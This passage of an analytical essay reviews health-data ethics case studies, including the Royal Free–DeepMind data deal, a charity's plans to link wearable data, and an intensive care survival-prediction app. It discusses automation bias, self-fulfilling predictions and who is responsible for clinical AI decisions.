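The conditions protect the science better than the patients. The committee worries about consent and confidentiality at the start, but it selects neither autonomy nor privacy as a value, and no condition gives patients a way to refuse. Telling patients about the funding has little point if they can do nothing about it. The data-sharing condition could leave them worse off, because it makes public sharing the default for data about people with hepatitis C, an infection that can carry stigma, although Xafis and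 Labude rejected open release for Dr A's records of resistant bacteria. Other researchers could check the analysis just as well through a restricted repository.

The health service already bars industry funders from direct involvement in analysing or publishing results, so it is hard to see why the company needs the coded records at all, and the committee should have asked. The committee also counts the departmental funding as a benefit of approval without considering that its own institution will receive the money, which is a conflict of interest of the kind that reflexivity should reveal.

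Unlike the Framework, Lipworth's version of the six steps has separate steps for getting the facts and for considering other perspectives, and it combines listing the options, weighing them and choosing one into a single step. The fact-finding step is an improvement because it leads the committee to ask who will control the research and what the contracts allow, and many ethical disputes depend on details like these.

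### The Royal Free, DeepMind and the kidney app

*Big Data and Public-Private Partnerships in Healthcare and Research* (Ballantyne and Stewart, 2019) uses a real case from 2015, when Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gave identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

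The deal was four years old when the paper appeared, so there are no options to compare. Ballantyne and Stewart ask whether the NHS acted as a responsible steward of the data, applying the values of public benefit, stewardship, transparency and engagement. The paper therefore reviews someone else's decision and does not show the six steps in use.

The paper is most helpful on the different ways a use of data can fail. Law governs what people may do, ethics governs what they should do, and social licence depends on whether those affected accept the use. A use can meet one of these standards and fail another, as care.data did. A popular and lawful project could still be unethical, for example if it helped most patients by exposing a small, unpopular group to discrimination.

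Several facts in Ballantyne and Stewart's paper need correcting. The data came from one hospital trust, the Royal Free London, not the whole NHS. The records were partial, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, although the paper calls them complete. DeepMind was a company founded in London in 2010, according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. It never belonged to University College London, although the paper says Google bought "University College London's DeepMind". The paper is also wrong that DeepMind was using AI to detect kidney injury, because its Streams app ran on an algorithm that the NHS had developed, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*.

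Even so, the regulator announced in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had broken data protection law in the deal, mainly because patients did not know about the testing and would not have expected it. The trust had argued that the testing was part of patients' direct care, so their consent was implied. The ICO rejected this, reasoning that somebody who had visited the emergency department once in the previous five years would not expect a technology company to receive their record to test an app. The trust had also failed to show that it needed to hand over 1.6 million records, and had not assessed the privacy risks before it began.

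The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. It did not fine the trust. In August 2018, after the audit report came out, the ICO (2018) was still asking the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, about the report's approach to confidentiality.

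The ruling was against the trust, because the trust controlled the data and DeepMind processed it on the trust's instructions. DeepMind still accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that the company had thought of its work as technology for clinicians and had not done enough to involve patients and the public.

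On ethics, Ballantyne and Stewart criticise the speed of the deal and the lack of consultation. They say the trust could have asked the National Data Guardian, sought a research ethics review, assessed the privacy risks, notified the public and let patients opt out. These are sensible suggestions, but proportionality is not among their four values. It would have led to the most useful question, which is why testing an app for one condition required the records of everyone who had visited in five years. A smaller sample, or invented records, might have been enough for much of the work.

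Their evidence about public acceptance is weaker. They quote four prominent critics, including the Information Commissioner and the National Data Guardian, but no patients. Two of the four worried mostly about whether the country was getting enough value from its data. A survey of the trust's patients would have been better evidence.

Ballantyne and Stewart also suggest that slower negotiations might have won the NHS a share in the app. Later events support their concern, though for a different reason. Google's health division took over Streams, and Google withdrew the app in 2021 while the Royal Free was still using it. A share of the profits would not have helped much by then. A hospital needs a contract that lets it keep running a tool its staff depend on. In *A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health*, Bak, Horbach and colleagues (2025) reviewed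 46 studies. They recommend settling ownership and prices at the start, with free access for the public health system to whatever the partnership produces. They also favour asking for consent whenever partners use data beyond direct care, unless there are good reasons for a clear opt-out system.

Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of 1.6 million patients. The High Court threw out the claim, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) attributes the outcome to the form of the lawsuit. Everyone in a representative action must have the same interest, so the claim is only as strong as the weakest case in the group. Here, the weakest case was a hypothetical patient who had visited once, for nothing sensitive, and might even have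 posted about it on social media. Such a patient might have no reasonable expectation of privacy, so the whole claim failed.

A regulator found that the trust had broken the law, but the lawsuit brought on the patients' behalf won them no compensation. The judges did not find that the data transfer was lawful, and they did not consider what a patient with, say, an HIV diagnosis could win alone. But few people will sue individually over a record they never knew had been transferred. Anyone planning a similar partnership should therefore have safeguards in place before any data is transferred, rather than count on the courts to provide a remedy afterwards.

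### A charity that wants to join everything up

In the previous cases the data stayed within healthcare and research. Laurie (2019), in *Cross-Sectoral Big Data*, considers what happens when it moves between health and other sectors. This can be useful, as when relief workers used mobile phone data after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti to see where more than half a million people had gone. But a stated health purpose can also hide other motives. American employers have hired companies to search staff information for signs of diabetes risk or pregnancy, often to steer employees towards health services and save money.

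Laurie's invented decision-maker is the Veteris Foundation, a charity that works on the problems of an ageing population. It has helped to develop an app and a wearable device that record heart rate, blood pressure, blood sugar, food intake, weight and movement. The manufacturer receives all the data from its devices, and the people wearing them do not know what happens to it. The charity now has five plans:

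- link the data to electronic health records
- make the combined dataset openly available for research on ageing
- give free devices to people aged 65 and over to support care at home
- share health and mobility data with social services, and get social care records in return to improve its algorithms
- look for further datasets to link

Laurie names four relevant substantive values (privacy, public benefit, proportionality and stewardship) and five procedural ones (transparency, reasonableness, accountability, engagement and trustworthiness). Proportionality applies to the approval process as well as to the risks. If every sector runs its own committee, researchers may have to get the same project approved several times, so Laurie asks whether the committees could agree on common values and accept one another's approvals.

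Braunack-Mayer, Carolan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical issues in big data*, interviewed 18 people in Australia who used or shared large datasets in health or higher education. Both groups thought privacy, transparency and consent were important, but they disagreed about what data is for. If social services and hospitals differ in the same way, they could agree on the same list of values and still disagree about whether a particular use is acceptable.

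Laurie departs from the six steps at the decisive point, merging steps 4 and 5 and turning them largely into a test of whether an organisation is ready to share data. The organisation should work out which obstacles are legal, which are partly ethical, and which come from habit or mistaken beliefs about the law. This is good advice for a cautious public body that refuses every request, but Veteris is eager to share and needs help deciding what not to do. Laurie concludes that each of the five plans should go through the balancing process, but does not carry it out for any of them.

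The fifth plan specifies no dataset or purpose, so nobody can judge whether it is proportionate, and Veteris should drop it until it has something specific to propose. Daily records of a person's movements and heart rate, linked to a medical history, are poorly suited to open release. By Xafis and Labude's standards, they need restricted or controlled access.

The free devices and the link to health records are easier to defend, provided that people agree to them. Laurie doubts that consent will work well, because the data flows are hard to explain and communication with older people may be difficult. The data flows are a real problem, but the difficulty of communication is a weak reason for not asking, since most people over 65 can understand a clear question. Unlike Dr A, Veteris can also reach its users through the app whenever it proposes a new use.

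The exchange with social services needs the most care. Laurie asks whether greater efficiency is a good enough reason to share the data, but leaves out the danger that a council could use a record of somebody walking well on a few good days to cut that person's home help. Veteris could require social services to plan day centres using only totals, and never to use individual records to decide who gets support. Before doing any of this, Veteris should tell its current users what the manufacturer does with their data.

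## Deciding whether to use an AI prediction tool in intensive care

The remaining domain paper, *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* (Lysaght, Lim and colleagues, 2019), discusses clinical decision support systems, which analyse patient data and offer clinicians a diagnosis, prediction or warning. Their output may affect whether a patient goes on being treated. A typical system monitors the electronic health record as staff type into it, combines the entries with test results and scans, and looks for patterns associated with a particular outcome in earlier patients. Older systems followed rules that people had written, but newer ones learn the patterns themselves, and some go on learning from each new patient.

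Lysaght and colleagues have four concerns about these systems. The first is that some are so complex that even software engineers cannot tell how they reach a result, which makes it hard to know whether to follow the result or the doctor when a doctor disagrees with it. The second is bias. Patients with little money or poor access to care tend to have worse outcomes, so a system may learn to predict worse outcomes for people like them, and insurers could use those predictions to charge them more.

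The third concern is that pursuing efficiency can leave patients with less control over their data. A hospital could quickly find out that a cheap generic drug is better value than a branded one and spend the savings elsewhere, but only if patient data is shared freely. The last concern is that doctors become researchers as well as carers. The software works better if they record everything in a standard form, but doing so can take their attention away from the patient. Hospitals can reduce this conflict by drawing the data from doctors' normal work, so that nobody has to enter it twice.

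### The intensive care case

In the worked case, a developer proposes an app to the head of an intensive care unit at a large university hospital. The app would predict, in real time, which patients have a significant chance of surviving to discharge and recovering their ability to function. It would also help administrators plan beds and staff.

There is a good case for using the tool. Intensive treatment can be painful and may only prolong dying, and doctors know that their own forecasts are subjective. A better forecast could spare some patients useless treatment and help families use the remaining time well. Hospitals already use scoring systems such as APACHE to make forecasts, and the tool would save staff time by taking its data directly from the patient's record. But patients could lose treatment that would have saved them, and families might feel that the doctors had abandoned a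 relative to a machine.

Lysaght and colleagues choose professional integrity and public benefit as the main substantive values, with transparency and accountability as the procedural ones. They consider two options, adopting the app or not adopting it, and support adopting it to assist doctors. The main aim must be to spare patients burdensome treatment that cannot help them. Savings may follow, but if they were the main reason, families could fairly suspect that the hospital was judging what a patient's life was worth. The safeguards are:

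- Research shows that the app is accurate before the unit starts using it.
- Doctors make the final decisions and remain accountable for them.
- Doctors can see how the app reached a prediction, especially one they disagree with.
- Staff tell the patient or family that they are using the app, and that it cannot make judgements about values.
- The wishes and needs of patients and families still count in every decision.

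The condition about aims is hard to enforce, because using a prediction to spare a patient a useless operation also frees a bed. The head of the unit may put patients first while managers under pressure to save money use the predictions differently. Limiting who sees the predictions would be safer. Bed managers need to know how many beds will probably be free next week, but not each patient's chance of survival.

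The app also contains a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how much recovery counts as "functional". A patient who goes home in a wheelchair and needs daily help might count as a failure under the developer's definition but be quite content with the result. Giving doctors the final decision does not solve this if the prediction they see already combines survival with somebody else's idea of an acceptable life. The app should report survival and functional recovery separately and include a definition of "functional". Autonomy would have been the obvious value to raise here, but it is not among the four values.

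Justice is also missing from the four. Lysaght and colleagues say the unit may consider it if evidence of systematic bias emerges, but that is unlikely unless somebody looks for it. They also ask developers to build in ways of detecting bias, and the unit should insist on this. Before using the app, the unit should check whether its predictions are wrong more often, or too pessimistic more often, for some groups of patients.

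### How a prediction can make itself come true

Lysaght and colleagues warn that if doctors rely on the app alone, its prediction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They give no worked example, but invented numbers show how serious this could be.

Suppose the app predicts that 100 patients will die. With full treatment, 70 would die and 30 would live, so the app would be right 70% of the time. But the doctors trust it and withdraw treatment from 80 of the 100. All 80 die, including 24 who would have lived. Of the 20 who continue treatment, 14 die and six live.

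| | Patients | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment withdrawn | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Treatment continued | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| What the hospital records | 100 | 94 | 6 |

The app now appears to be right 94% of the time. The 24 avoidable deaths count as correct predictions, and nobody can tell from the totals that anything went wrong. If the developer retrains the app on these results, it will put such patients' chance of survival at 6% instead of 30%, which gives doctors even more reason to withdraw treatment from the next 100.

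Lysaght and colleagues propose that the app record how clinicians made their decisions, to keep biased data out of the retraining. Such a record is necessary, but it only identifies the problem cases. If the developer leaves out the 80 patients, the app has to learn from the other 20, who may have continued treatment because they looked stronger or had more insistent families.

It would help to consider a third option that the paper omits. The hospital could run the app for several months without showing its predictions to anyone on the unit, then compare them with what happened. The predictions could not cause any deaths during that time. Even so, the app could repeat doctors' mistakes, because doctors already withdraw treatment when they expect a patient to die, and an app trained on their past records will have learned from those decisions. Lysaght and colleagues say that doctors can be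 more confident when the app agrees with them, but it may agree partly because it learned from doctors' own judgments.

### Whether doctors would defer to the app

In 2019 Lysaght and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that doctors would rely on such a system so heavily that they disregarded their own judgement. They thought this especially unlikely at the end of life, where decisions are moral as well as clinical.

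Their own account of the law gives a reason to doubt this. They expect a doctor's decision to come under scrutiny if the doctor overrides the software and the patient is harmed. A doctor who has to justify only disagreements with the software has a good reason to agree with it. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, describes this problem, usually called automation bias, as the tendency to accept an automated system's judgements by default, as if they were final and better than a human's, and considers it the major risk of decision support systems.

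Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The software can raise this rate while it is switched on. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025) reports a Danish trial with 795 patients in which the rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it. The improvement was clear among experienced doctors but not among those who had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer.

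Doctors' performance when the software is off is more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, saw their detection rate fall from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

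Other evidence suggests the opposite for trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

The Polish study is about doctors losing a skill, which is different from deferring to a machine against their own judgement. To test deference directly, researchers would have to show doctors some wrong recommendations and count how many abandoned a correct opinion. Still, the study makes it unwise to assume that using software every day won't affect experienced doctors. In intensive care, doctors could write down their own forecast before they see the app's. This would keep them practising the skill and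 let the hospital see how often they changed their minds and whether the changes were improvements.

### Explanation or proven performance

Lysaght and colleagues say clinicians should not rely on a system unless they understand the logic behind its recommendation. But they also compare these systems to an X-ray machine, which a doctor can use without knowing how it is built, as long as the doctor knows how well it performs and where it fails. That comparison supports a different rule, under which good evidence of performance would be enough.

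The best reason to want an explanation is that a system with a good average record can still be badly wrong about one patient. An explanation might show that the app gave a woman a 5% chance of survival mainly because of a blood result. If her doctor knows that the laboratory mixed up the samples, the doctor can ignore the prediction. Without the explanation, the doctor might never discover that the prediction relied on the wrong result. Explanations can also reveal bias, and they give a family reasons they can question.

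The case for relying on performance is that requiring explanations for everything may exclude the most accurate systems. *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues Arising from Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a consultation paper from Singapore's national Bioethics Advisory Committee, describes this trade-off. People can follow a single decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, but not a prediction that combines thousands of trees. The committee recommends caution with systems that nobody can explain, and says researchers should test every system in the setting where people will use it, ideally in a randomised trial.

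A strict rule that doctors must ignore any prediction they cannot understand would also stop an opaque intensive care app from ever correcting them. They would probably notice that they didn't understand a prediction only when it differed from their own judgment, so in practice the app would reassure them whether they were right or wrong.

For most tools, strong trial evidence should count for more than an explanation. The intensive care app is harder to evaluate because, while an X-ray image does not change whether a bone is broken, the app's predictions can change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. A high accuracy score therefore proves less than it seems to. An explanation would not fix this, since it can show that the app relied on a patient's age and kidney function without showing that doctors used to withdraw treatment early from such patients. The unit needs a trial that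 compares patients' outcomes, including survival, with and without the app. It should also ask for explanations so that doctors can catch individual mistakes.

### Context and social cues

The third claim from 2019 is that AI was "so far unable to detect contextual factors and social cues", so conversations about values should stay with doctors. The Bioethics Advisory Committee similarly wrote in 2023 that AI could not yet process emotions and ethics as humans would, and Lozano repeats the argument that AI models are insensitive to patients' values, but neither offers a test of these claims.

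The claim is out of date for AI in general, since language models can now follow a long conversation and respond to hesitation or distress in it. It may still be true of the app, which takes its data from the health record and not from family meetings. If a daughter explains that her father would hate to live in a nursing home, the app cannot take this into account unless somebody enters it. A developer could change what data the app receives. The Bioethics Advisory Committee suggests including quality of life and patients' own health goals, so that a system does not simply maximise survival.

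Lysaght and colleagues rest part of their case for human decisions on what AI cannot do. If that were the only reason, the case would weaken as AI improved. A better reason is that the decision belongs to the patient, or to those who speak for the patient, and a doctor has to answer to them for it. This would be true even if the app could identify the father's wishes perfectly.

### What later work made of the paper

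Lozano discusses the paper more closely than any other later writer, and presents it as one of two proposals for building ethics into clinical decision support. He summarises its method as four steps: state the problem, get the facts, identify the values, then consider the options and decide. These match the headings of the intensive care case, which leaves out examining one's own interests and communicating the decision, both parts of the Framework's six steps. Lozano also connects the method to the four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), but Lysaght and colleagues do not organise their case around those principles.

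Lozano calls the proposal "very interesting" but finds two weaknesses. One is that it assumes people reason their way to moral decisions, when psychological research suggests that they often judge by intuition first and find reasons afterwards. This is a useful warning to a head of unit who already wants the app and might follow the steps only to justify buying it. It is a weaker argument against having steps at all, because people who tend to rationalise need some way to check themselves.

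The other weakness is the lack of a solid normative foundation, meaning an account of why following this procedure should make a decision legitimate. The Framework is deliberately not based on a single moral theory, so its lack of a foundation reflects a disagreement rather than an oversight. Lozano would base the procedure on discourse ethics, a theory developed by the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. On this view, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free and equal discussion.

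Many intensive care patients are unconscious and cannot be consulted. But the hospital could ask former patients, bereaved families and disabled people what level of recovery the app should count as a good outcome. They may well know more about this than the developer does. The intensive care case would have been better if it had included engagement among its values. If a discussion ends without agreement, the head of the unit still has to decide.

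SHAPES went on to convene an AI working group in Singapore in 2023, with experts from several countries. The group produced several academic papers and a guidance document on biomedical research involving AI, according to the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore (SHAPES)*. Nord-Bronzyk and Dunn wrote the guidance document, *Ethical Considerations for the Translational Application and Review of Biomedical Research* (2024), and acknowledge SHAPES's ongoing work as the foundation for their arguments. SHAPES's publications from 2024 and 2025 also include papers on how much risk is reasonable in a new AI triage tool, and on when humans can leave some medical imaging decisions to AI.

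The link with the Bioethics Advisory Committee is easier to establish. Its consultation paper cites the Framework as one of several guidelines it is meant to complement, and again on the definition of big data. But the committee uses its own principles: respect for persons, solidarity, justice, proportionality and sustainability, and procedural principles such as transparency and consistency. Many of these overlap with the Framework's values, though sustainability, which covers the environmental impact of computing, is new. Ngiam, who co-wrote the 2019 AI paper, co-chaired the review group and Laurie was a member, but that does not show that the overlap came from the Framework.

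The committee released its final report on 21 February 2025, after considering public feedback, according to Rahmat Lim's law firm notice *Bioethics Advisory Committee releases report on ethical use of big data* (2025). The committee had described the consultation paper as an adapted version of that report, so the final text probably also treats the Framework as a companion rather than a method it adopts.

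The Bioethics Advisory Committee (BAC) also divides responsibility for mistakes differently from Lysaght and colleagues, who make developers responsible for ensuring that recommendations can be explained but leave responsibility for every clinical decision with the doctor. The BAC assigns responsibility according to what caused the wrong decision. Researchers answer for faults in the algorithm or in how they adapted it, developers for deploying the model wrongly, and clinicians for using it without properly evaluating the evidence or for the wrong purpose. This is fairer to an intensive care doctor, who cannot inspect the code. However, the BAC limited its consultation to research and selected uses in clinical research, so a hospital that wants to use such an app in everyday care would have to agree on who is responsible for what in its contract with the developer.
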